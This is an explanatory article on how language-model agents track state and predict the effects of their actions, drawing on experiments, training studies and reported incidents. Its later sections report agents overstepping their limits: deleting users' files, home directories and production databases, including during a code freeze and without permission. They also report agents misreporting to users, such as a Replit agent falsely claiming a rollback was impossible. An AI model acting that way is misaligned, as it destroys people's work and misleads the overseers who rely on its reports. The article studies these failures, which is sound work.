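Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly reacted to the toggle. The note itself caused many of the model's attempts to move the locked file, since it made only 10 when the program removed the notes. Reasoning made both models respond to the event, and Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file before doing anything else.

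In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining mistakes, the job had toggled the same file earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In eleven cases the reasoning even included the claim that the job had toggled the file "again". Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with the command it followed and told the model that each one was a separate event. In a new run, this reduced the mistakes from 26 to 13. The labels had no clear effect without reasoning, so they seem to help only when the model is counting the events.

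Personal AI assistants that remember earlier conversations have a similar problem. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information makes a stored memory invalid. It found that models often accept an outdated assumption when a user's question contains one.

### Filler, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

Reasoning might help simply because it gives the model more computation before it acts, whatever the text says. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore took 400 saved prompts for each model and changed what came just before the command. They used a row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning, reasoning that the model had written for a different episode, or a correct table of every file's lock and location. Here are the violations out of all attempts to move or delete a file:

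| Before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Correct table | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

These rates are higher than in the full episodes partly because the saved prompts all come from the third turn or later. The dots made little difference, so extra text alone wasn't enough. Reasoning from another episode, which was about the right kind of task but described the wrong locks, didn't lower either model's violation rate.

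The comparison with and without the table is the most informative, because the table removes the need to track anything. The table helped the models do more of the task. Qwen3-8B made 69 attempts on unlocked files with it, up from 22 without it. But Qwen3-8B also made more attempts on locked files, even though it answered questions about the locks almost perfectly. It mostly stopped checking files and started moving them. GPT-5.4 had a related problem in the simulated kitchen, where tracking the state wasn't enough to reduce contamination.

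Mouseli and Moayedi next tested whether a model would follow its reasoning when it conflicted with the history it was given. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether the opening line described a file as locked or unlocked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning within each pair. Before the swap, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never tried to move the locked one. When it was given the locked history with the reasoning from the unlocked one, it tried to move the file in 43 pairs.

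The results were similar for Qwen3-8B when the job had toggled the file once, but not for Qwen3.5-9B. After a toggle, Qwen3.5-9B's own reasoning reduced its attempts to move the locked file from 98 to 7 out of 303, but did not make it move the unlocked file more often. Exchanging the reasoning changed little.

The models seem to act more on the plan in their reasoning than on any single statement about a lock. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the explicit statements of the lock value, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. One edited text described alpha as unlocked but still ruled out touching it, and the model left it alone.

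### Asking whether the file is locked

A developer who wants to know whether an agent has understood the situation could simply ask it. Mouseli and Moayedi asked the models whether a given file was currently locked, and calculated

score = log P("locked") − log P("unlocked")

from the probabilities of the next word. They then measured how often a randomly chosen locked file scored higher than a randomly chosen unlocked one. Guessing would give 0.5. If the job hadn't toggled the file since the prompt last stated its lock, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 without reasoning. After an odd number of toggles, when the stated value was out of date, it scored 0.28. That is worse than guessing, because the model usually favoured the old value. Its own reasoning raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated values whether or not it had reasoned.

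Does the model use the same information to answer the question as it uses to choose a command? Mouseli and Moayedi compared the two using pairs of prompts that differed only in a file's opening lock value. After the same history, they asked either for the state of the lock or for a command. They ran the model on the unlocked version, replaced its activations in one part of the prompt with those from the locked version, and measured

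R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked)

Here x is either the score above or the log-probability of the command to move the file. R is 1 if the replaced activations account for the whole difference between the two versions, and 0 if they account for none of it.

Replacing Qwen3-8B's activations in the history after the opening lock value gave an R of up to 0.57 for its choice of command, but at most 0.19 for its answer to the question. Replacing the activations in the question itself gave an R of up to 0.72 for the answer. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern.

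Part of this difference is to be expected, because the question names a file and the model can look up that file's lock as it reads. When asked for a command, the model has to choose the file itself. The answer is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, since asking about a lock may make the model retrieve a fact that it wouldn't have used when choosing a command.

If the developer asks Qwen3-8B about a locked file that the job has never toggled, the model will almost certainly answer that it is locked. Yet when acting without reasoning, the model made most of its violations on files whose last stated lock value was still correct. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model will respect the lock when it acts, and probes have the same limitation. A better test is to put the agent in a situation where the right command depends on the lock and check which command it gives.

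The reasoning a model writes just before acting is more informative, at least for Qwen3-8B, whose commands changed when its reasoning did. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test whether someone monitoring that reasoning could catch violations in time.

### From ten swaps to 2,048 operations

Other researchers have tested how many changes a model can follow. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave five models three kinds of puzzle with up to ten changes each. In one, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and repeatedly swap what they are holding. The model has to say what one of them holds at the end. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, based on about 50 puzzles for each figure:

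| | No swaps | 2 swaps | 10 swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 45 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason | 100 | 47 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 58 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, told to reason | 100 | 72 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason | 100 | 98 | 100 |

All the models could interpret the puzzle, since they answered correctly when nobody swapped anything. Written reasoning helped Llama 3 70B a lot but helped GPT-3.5 little after the first swap, because an early mistake carries over into every later step. GPT-4o's answers grew longer with the number of changes even without instructions to reason, so it was probably reasoning in both conditions.

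The type of change also matters. In another puzzle, switches turned the lights in certain rooms on or off, so each room's light depended only on the last switch to affect it. After ten presses, Llama 3 70B was right 68% of the time without being told to reason, and 98% with that instruction.

These models are now old, but newer ones also fail if the history is long enough. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when each change replaced a value. When the new value depended on an old one, as it does when a job toggles a lock, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

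In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Claude's responses were cut off by the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt contained the current state. They had trouble reconstructing the state, whereas Qwen3-8B often tried to move locked files even when given the correct table.

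It is therefore uncertain how far the lock results apply to current agents. Mouseli and Moayedi tested only small open models from one developer, in one toy file system. Guo and colleagues tested four reasoning models on purchasing and scheduling problems with changing requirements. Each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the remaining responses were invalid or incomplete. These models had no apparent trouble acting on what they had worked out, though the problems didn't require them to follow thousands of changes.

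## Training agents to predict the results of their actions

An agent that predicts the effects of its actions more accurately should act better, just as someone who knows that an airline won't refund a ticket hesitates before buying it. Many researchers have built or trained agents on this assumption, and the agents have usually improved. However, training an agent to predict may help for reasons that have little to do with prediction, and an agent may still choose badly even when it has a perfect prediction.

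### Simulating a click before making it

Researchers applied the idea early to web agents, because online orders and posts are hard to undo. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, give the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable plane ticket. They tested GPT-4o and three other models on 100 tasks from a set of imitation websites. Each model was shown a page and the correct action, then had to choose between the real next page and a similar page from the same session. The models chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

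In a second test, the models had to choose the right action from ten. GPT-4o did this 53% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 73% when it could also read the page each action would lead to, so it was able to use outcomes it was given.

Chae and colleagues concluded that these models had no world model. That's too strong, since telling two similar web pages apart also takes close attention to detail, and GPT-4 could predict most direct effects in the text games. But the second test gave researchers a good reason to build agents that look ahead. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built one called WebDreamer, which repeats four steps:

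1. A language model proposes several actions and drops those that seem irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a model describes what would change on the page.
3. A model scores each predicted result as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (incorrect), and WebDreamer averages several such scores.
4. The agent performs the action with the highest average.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on one set of imitation websites (VisualWebArena) and two sets of real ones. GPT-4o and both Qwen models were trained on images as well as text.

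| Model that predicts the changes | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, the agent acts directly | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

An agent that tried actions on the website and undid the bad ones scored slightly higher on VisualWebArena, at 26.2%, but took about four times as long. It also had to reset the website to undo actions, which an agent can't do on a real shopping site after placing an order.

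The gap between the first two rows could come partly from considering several actions and scoring them, regardless of how good the predictions are. The last two rows are a better test of prediction quality because they differ only in the model WebDreamer uses to make predictions. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after further training on 3.1 million interactions, each with a description of what the action changed. The improvement should therefore come from better predictions, but it was small, at 4 tasks out of 100 on Online-Mind2Web and 5 out of 104 on Mind2Web-Live.

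### Coin flips as a reward

Simulating every option takes time, so newer methods train the agent to predict the effects of its actions, then let it act without simulating them. *From Word to World*, the study that replayed simulated plans, reported a gain from this kind of training. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains come from learning about effects or from something else in the training.

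They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-trained model with 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 recorded steps from the simulated home ALFWorld. In training, the model read the history, the current observation and an action, reasoned about the effect, and wrote what the game would reply. It did this eight times for each step. The training method, GRPO, then calculated

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

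for each answer, making answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Nothing in this training rewarded the model for completing a household task.

Che and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **No extra training.**
- **True observations.** An answer earned 1 if it was close enough to the game's real reply (a cosine above 0.8 between vectors for the two texts) and 0 otherwise.
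- **Mismatched observations.** The rule was the same, but the target was a real reply to some other step, so the model earned rewards for predicting the wrong effect.
- **Coin flips.** Each answer earned 1 or 0 at random.

They then had each version play ALFWorld, both with a list of the available actions in the prompt and without one. They also had another language model judge its predictions on 1,200 steps. All figures are percentages:

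| | Correct predictions | Success, actions listed | Solved within 64 tries, listed | Success, not listed | Solved within 64 tries, not listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

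With the actions listed, training on true observations more than tripled success on a single attempt. But the version trained on the wrong effects did nearly as well, even though it predicted much worse than before training, and training on coin flips alone produced about three quarters of the gain. The first two rows therefore don't show that learning to predict made the agent better.

Without the list, the order reversed. The version trained on true observations made the best predictions of the three trained versions and completed the fewest tasks. ScienceWorld, the game of simple experiments, showed a similar split. There, predictions were right 71.7% of the time after training on true observations and 10.1% after training on mismatched ones, yet the model solved 11.5% of tasks within 64 tries in the first case and 14.5% in the second. (The abstract says that mismatched targets lowered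 prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6% across the experiments, but these are percentage points.)

A coin-flip reward favours no answer over any other on average, so the improvement must come from some other part of the procedure. Even with the actions listed, 63% of the untrained model's steps led to no action, because it broke the required format, worded a command wrongly or ignored a precondition. After training, this share fell to between 14% and 20%, whichever reward the model had received. Practice at reasoning and then answering in a fixed format could prevent many of these failures without teaching the model anything about the effects of its actions.

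The three trained versions also got stuck less, spending 2% to 3% of their steps repeating a cycle of actions, compared with 25% for the untrained model. They also compared alternatives slightly more often. In one game, the version trained on mismatched observations was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It predicted that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave anyway, and the apple heated.

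### What the coin flips leave open

These controls show that better scores after prediction training don't prove that better prediction caused them. But prediction may still be useful. With the actions listed, true observations gave the highest success on a single attempt, about 7 points above coin flips.

The mismatched condition also gave the model information about the game, because its targets were genuine ALFWorld replies that could teach the model how the game describes rooms and objects. Another control suggests that the model learned something useful in this condition. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the eight answers, success fell from 34.6% to 31.7%, although the model's predictions improved from 27.3% to 49.6% correct. With true observations, shuffling lowered success more, from 37.3% to 28.4%.

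The prompt for acting asked the model to reason about its situation but did not ask it to predict what an action would do. The experiment therefore tested whether practice at prediction improves choices by itself. A model might benefit more if it were made to predict the effects of actions before choosing one.

The tasks also left little room for prediction to help. An agent in ALFWorld that opens the wrong drawer can open another one. Che and colleagues repeated the coin-flip training with an image-trained 7-billion-parameter model on VisualWebArena, and the number of tasks solved within 64 tries rose from 70 to 80 out of 201. But they had left out the tasks in which foresight should help most, such as placing orders and publishing posts, because these change the website for later attempts.

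### Prediction alongside a task reward

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, got the opposite result from similar controls. Their agents did ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for completing tasks. Each practice step also produced a reply from the environment, and the same model trained to predict that reply:

total loss = task loss + λ × prediction loss

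λ = 1 − (average reward / maximum possible reward)

The average is over several attempts at the same task. If the agent fails every time, λ is 1 and prediction counts fully. If it always succeeds, λ is 0. Here are the success rates for a text-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs:

| Added to the task reward | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 70.0% | 60.6% |
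| True observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Observations matched with the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

In Lu and colleagues' study, most of the benefit disappeared when the observations were wrong. I think the two studies are compatible. Lu and colleagues' agent had already learned from the task reward to issue valid commands and finish its tasks, so extra training of any kind had less to fix, and the remaining improvement depended on correct information about effects. Che and colleagues started with a model whose commands were mostly rejected, and almost any training helped with that. The studies also differed in how they trained the model to predict, so this explanation needs a direct test.

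The gains were smaller for stronger agents. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a better method of reinforcement learning, success in ALFWorld rose only from 90.8% to 91.8%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the largest gain, from 4.0% to 62.2% in WebShop. It had almost never received the task reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from until it was also trained to predict the results of its actions.

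The results also depend on which parts of a reply the model tries to predict. If p is the probability the model gives to the next token, the usual loss is −log p, and the pressure it puts on the model to raise p is proportional to 1 − p. This pressure is greatest for tokens the model can't predict, such as a random product name in a shop. Lu and colleagues instead used the loss 1 − p, for which the pressure is proportional to p(1 − p), so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a pressure of about 0.01 instead of 0.99. They also stopped training on tokens once p exceeded 0.2. With the usual loss, the agents scored 68.5% in ALFWorld and 57.2% in WebShop, which was worse than with no prediction. Agents can evidently waste training on details that don't affect their decisions.

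### Putting a value on each predicted state

A long reply may contain nothing that matters, while a short one may decide the task. Opening a cabinet can reveal a dozen objects that are irrelevant to the goal. Heating a mug prints one line, but if the task requires a hot mug, that line is essential. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, therefore judged each predicted state by the agent's chance of completing its task from there. PPO, the reinforcement learning method they built on, already trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate that probability. They added a model that predicts the next state and used the critic to value its predictions. The value of an action a is then

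q(a) = V(predicted state after a)

where V is the critic's estimate.

Before using this in training, they tested it on an agent that they kept fixed. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent, a text-trained model with 4 billion parameters, proposed an action four times. The table shows how often it completed the task under different ways of choosing among the proposals:

| Choice among the four proposals | Success |
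| --- | --- |
| The most common one | 56.9% |
| Highest value, with an untrained model predicting the states | 61.7% |
| Highest value, with a trained model predicting the states | 66.4% |
| Highest value, with the real next states | 70.4% |

With the same agent and critic, success rose as the predictions improved. This is good evidence for the original hypothesis, provided that something evaluates each prediction and the agent acts on that evaluation. The trained predictor exactly matched the game's reply 99.7% of the time when the reply followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the reply revealed new objects.

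The critic put two actions in the right order 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. But it correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had led to success in all three trials and the other in none. It was also usually right when it gave two actions very different values, so Gao and colleagues gave a comparison more weight in training if earlier comparisons with a similar gap in values had matched the actual results.

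The full method trains the agent on these comparisons, after which it needs neither the predictor nor the critic. With a similar amount of practice, the method raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, averaged over three runs. Agents trained this way also made fewer mistakes in the order of their actions. In tasks that required heating, cooling or cleaning an object, ordinary agents put the object in place too early in 41% of the episodes in which they had picked it up, compared with 17% for agents trained with the full method.

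One ScienceWorld task shows how this can prevent a failure that isn't immediately apparent. The agent has to choose a non-living thing with the "focus" command and then move it into a box. If it focuses on the air, the game continues, but the agent can't put the air into the box. Critics from three training runs assigned focusing on the air a value of 0.03 to 0.34, and walking to the hallway 0.54 to 0.80. Gao and colleagues then continued the game 24 times from each choice. The agent succeeded 19 times after going to the hallway and never after focusing on the air.

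Prediction's contribution to the gain is less clear. The method also plays extra branches from the middle of each episode, and a control with these branches but no predicted states reached 78.5% in ALFWorld and 40.8% in ScienceWorld. Another control replaced the predictor with a network that estimated an action's value without predicting its result. It reached 84.4% and 46.1%, while an otherwise identical version that used predicted states reached 88.4% and 47.2%. The gaps between these two versions are small compared with the variation between runs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing actions by their chance of success, with a smaller contribution from predicting the states they lead to.

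Gao and colleagues also tried the co-training method on their own model. The model did well in ALFWorld, at 85.4%, but reached only 35.6% in ScienceWorld, slightly less than with ordinary training. That was a single run, though with the best of three settings. ScienceWorld has longer descriptions and more tasks with intermediate steps, so an agent that learns to predict everything may have more trouble learning what matters.

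### A perfect simulator that agents use badly

What if an agent doesn't have to learn to predict, because it can ask for the outcome of any action before taking it? Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine image-trained models this option in four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling in, finding a place in a simulated building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. Here is how often each model used it at least once in a task, and how often it succeeded with and without access:

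| | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

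Six of the nine did worse with access to perfect predictions. The largest drop was 8 points, for the model that used the simulator most. (The paper's abstract mentions a drop of up to 5% and use in fewer than 1% of cases. The second figure comes from separate questions about pictures, for which the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it for those, and access hardly changed any model's score.)

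Some models repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. Others used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered average success on all four kinds of task.

But the rules of the experiment may have made the simulator look worse than it was. In the published algorithm, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates before every move would have only half as many moves for the task. This could partly explain why agents succeeded less often when they simulated more, and they may also have simulated more in harder tasks. Newer models, or models trained with such a tool, could do much better. Even so, accurate predictions weren't enough for these agents, whereas GPT-4o improved by 20 points when Chae and colleagues showed it the outcomes of all ten options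 side by side.

### From a prediction to a choice

To guide a choice, a prediction needs at least one alternative to compare it with and a measure of how good each outcome is. It should also include outcomes that are unlikely but serious. The standard way to combine these is to give each action the score

score(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where the sum is over every state s′ that might follow. WebDreamer approximates this by averaging over several simulations. Gao and colleagues use only the single reply that their predictor writes for each action, and they note that this leaves out the uncertainty.

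Suppose an agent has to remove candy 3 from the database and hasn't seen the delete rule. It estimates a 95% chance that only that row will go and a 5% chance that linked rows will go too. If it makes one prediction, it will predict the harmless result and delete the row. But suppose the harmless result is worth 1 and losing the linked rows is worth −50. Then deleting the row immediately scores

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.55

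If the agent looks up the rule first and deletes only if it is safe, it scores 0.95 minus a small penalty for looking. It should therefore look, even though the most likely outcome it predicted was that nothing would go wrong.

The −50 has to come from something other than better prediction. A critic like the one in Gao and colleagues learns only from whether the agent completed its task. If the task is to remove candy 3, the agent completes it whether or not the linked rows are deleted too. The critic would therefore learn to value both outcomes at 1, and even a perfect prediction that the linked rows would be deleted wouldn't stop the agent.

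## Files lost after a failed command in Gemini CLI

On 21 July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to reorganise a folder on his Windows computer and lost the files in it. Gemini CLI is a Google AI agent that uses a Gemini model to write and run commands on the user's computer. The task needed only two common commands, one to create a folder and one to move files, and the model's training data must have described both many times.

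### The missing folder

According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware and not a developer. He described the loss in a post called *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Programmers quoted the post and argued about it on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion copied on frontpage. Judging from their quotations and from WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the session went roughly like this:

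1. Gupta asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and to move everything in it to "anuraag_xyz project".
2. Gemini replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
3. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The new folder was supposed to appear one level up, a place that Windows writes as "..".
4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder.
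5. It found the subfolders still in place, because the asterisk doesn't cover them, and tried to move them separately.
6. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked Gemini to undo the moves. Gemini tried to bring the files back from the new folder and failed.

Gemini then wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically". It suggested that mkdir had failed silently and that Gemini had wrongly treated the moves as successful. Gupta's analysis also starts from a failed mkdir.

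The AI Incident Database's entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, relies on WinBuzzer's article and on the bug report Gupta filed on GitHub with a log of the session. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that his GitHub post has since been deleted. All of these accounts originate with Gupta, so they don't confirm one another.

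### What the move command does

According to Gupta, mkdir failed, so the destination folder didn't exist and Windows treated its name as a new name for each file. Windows renamed the first file "anuraag_xyz project", then replaced it with the second, and so on until only the last file was left. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had worked out this explanation with the help of AI, and he invited experts to correct him.

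He also wrote that Microsoft documents this behaviour, but Microsoft's page on the command doesn't cover what happens when the folder is missing. According to that page, move asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script (a saved list of commands). So Windows should have asked Gupta or Gemini about nearly every file. One reader on Hacker News suggested that Gemini CLI might have run the command as a batch script, which would have prevented the prompts.

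The asterisk is a bigger problem for the explanation. According to Ribbit App Development's *Move to a Different Directory*, a guide to the Windows Command Prompt, moving several files to a path that doesn't exist causes an error. PowerShell, a newer Windows command line, has its own version of the command, which Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes. Suppose a folder holds a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and someone moves all three at once to a folder called "new" that doesn't exist:

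| | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Gupta's explanation | Only c.txt survives, as a file called "new" |
| Command Prompt, according to Ribbit App Development | An error, and presumably all three files stay where they were |
| PowerShell, according to Microsoft | a.txt becomes a file called "new", then an error, and the others stay where they were |

According to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, the tool passed commands to the Command Prompt in July 2025. Mintlify's documentation of a later version lists PowerShell instead. The command should not have destroyed a folder full of files in either shell.

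Moving files one at a time is riskier. If the destination folder doesn't exist, the Command Prompt renames the file to the missing folder's name, and a second file moved the same way could replace the first if there is no confirmation prompt. That would produce the overwriting Gupta described, but the command he blamed moves all the files at once. Either way, a file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have remained in the parent folder, and a reader who went through the session's output found no sign of one.

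The evidence that Gupta's files were lost is stronger than the evidence for how it happened. The files were gone from the folder, but nobody seems to have established where they went or which command removed them.

### Knowing the command and knowing the state

If mkdir did fail, the model could have misunderstood the move command, wrongly believed that the command's precondition held, or failed to check.

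The move command made sense for a folder that exists, so Gemini seems to have represented its usual effect correctly, but it may not have represented what happens when the folder is missing. In its final message, Gemini wrote that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location", which doesn't match anything in the documentation, since the command named the location. But it wrote that message after the loss, to a user who wanted an explanation, so the message is weak evidence of what the model would have predicted beforehand.

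Gemini left off the backslash at the end of the destination, which is also a small sign that it didn't plan for the missing folder. Microsoft's example of moving several files includes this backslash, which marks the name as a folder. With the backslash, a missing folder causes an error even when moving a single file.

The belief that the folder existed is a better candidate, because on Gupta's account every later step followed from it, including the attempt to bring the files back from that folder. This belief would have been false from the start, unlike the outdated note in the experiment with locked files, which had once been true.

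The failed mkdir led to lost files because Gemini did not check whether the command had worked. Gupta criticised Gemini for not reading the result back after writing, for example by listing the parent folder to see whether the new one was there. Commands also normally return an exit code, which is 0 for success and another number for failure. Gemini CLI's documentation lists the exit code among the results the model receives, and recommends using it to determine whether a command worked.

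The program around the model may be partly at fault. One developer in the Hacker News discussion had seen coding agents get no indication that a terminal command had failed. If Gemini received a false report of success, its conclusion that the command had worked was reasonable given the evidence it had. Gemini also wrote that security rules prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that's true, the program let the model send files to a place it couldn't search, a problem that better knowledge of Windows alone wouldn't have fixed.

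### A home directory at the end of a command

In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clean up packages in an old code repository. It deleted most of the user's Mac. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the command, as Claude identified it from the log afterwards:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command rm deletes files. The letter r makes it delete folders and everything inside them, and f skips the confirmation prompts. The first three names are folders in the repository. Docker explains in a blog post about the incident that the system expands the last one to the user's home directory before rm runs. According to the user's post, copied in Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the home directory included the desktop, the documents and the stored passwords.

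All four folders existed, no other precondition failed, and the command did what it normally does. Checking afterwards would have confirmed the damage but not prevented it.

Claude easily explained the effect of "~/" once the user showed it the log. This is only weak evidence that the model had the knowledge and didn't use it when writing the command, like the models that planned dinner on a contaminated cutting board. The user had just lost everything, which was a strong hint that something in the log was catastrophic, so Claude faced a much easier question than the agent had.

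Another possibility is that the repository contained a folder literally named "~", which badly written scripts sometimes create. An agent that saw it in a listing might reasonably have tried to delete it without accounting for the shell rule that replaces an unquoted "~" with the path to the user's home directory. That agent would have failed to predict an effect that can't be inferred from the meaning of "delete" alone. The public accounts don't include the listing, so we can't tell whether this happened.

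### A database that wasn't lost

A few days before Gupta lost his files, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted the production database that his company's live service used. According to the AI Incident Database, the deletion was unauthorised and happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

The agent also wrongly classified its own action as irreversible. Lemkin wrote that it told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. ITPro reports that he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's report instead of relying on it.

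So in the Replit case, the agent both ignored an instruction and made a bad prediction about recovery. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a different case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted without permission, but they evidently understood the effects of their commands well enough to break into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Losses in 2026

*Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory*, a log of such incidents by the developer Yurukusa, includes one from about January 2026 in which a user lost four hours of uncommitted code to the command `git reset --hard`. The program Git saves snapshots of a project, called commits. This command returns the project's files to a chosen commit and discards any changes made to them since the last commit.

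How much work the command destroys depends on what has been committed. A developer who commented on Gupta's loss had seen Claude run nearly the same command a day earlier, after committing some unrelated files by mistake. He got his work back because Git keeps old commits for a while even when nothing points to them. The user in Yurukusa's log hadn't committed the four hours of work, so Git had no copy. An agent could know exactly what the command does and still destroy the work by assuming there was nothing left to commit. Running `git status` first would have shown the changes.

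A similar error occurred in the developer Alexey Grigorev's tools. According to Fortune (2026), a small mistake in setting up a new laptop caused his automation to misidentify which systems were real and which were safe to delete. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates but erased the production system instead. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent, and that letting it carry out the whole change had removed checks that should have stopped the deletion.

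Two more cases come from gentic.news, which summarises a developer's safety guide. In February 2026, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` on the folder of an app project without authorisation, and in April an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, along with the backups. These short summaries don't establish what either model believed. The April case does show that a backup doesn't make a deletion reversible if the agent can delete the backup too.

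### How common are these losses?

Despite these failures, there's a lot of evidence that agents usually handle files well. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours.

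Many of METR's tasks involve writing software, so an agent has to create, move and change files correctly many times to finish one. A model that often confused the effects of file commands couldn't work successfully for hours on such tasks. This is good evidence that misunderstanding the ordinary effects of commands isn't the main problem for current models.

A model's time horizon is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. A model can fail half of the tasks at its time horizon, and the measure doesn't distinguish a failure that leaves a program unfinished from one that erases a disk. An agent might also complete a task while deleting something unrelated to the task.

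Here is an invented example of how both kinds of evidence could be right. Suppose that a million people each have an agent run 1,000 commands a week, and that one command in 10 million destroys something important. Each person would wait about 190 years on average for a loss. Yet there would be

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 100

losses a week, which is plenty for a steady supply of horror stories.

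Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how often real agents cause such losses. Incident databases count reported losses, but not the commands that did no harm or the losses that nobody noticed or mentioned. The same incident can also appear in several places. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* combines the lost files with a separate security flaw in one AI-generated summary.

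### Checking before and after a command

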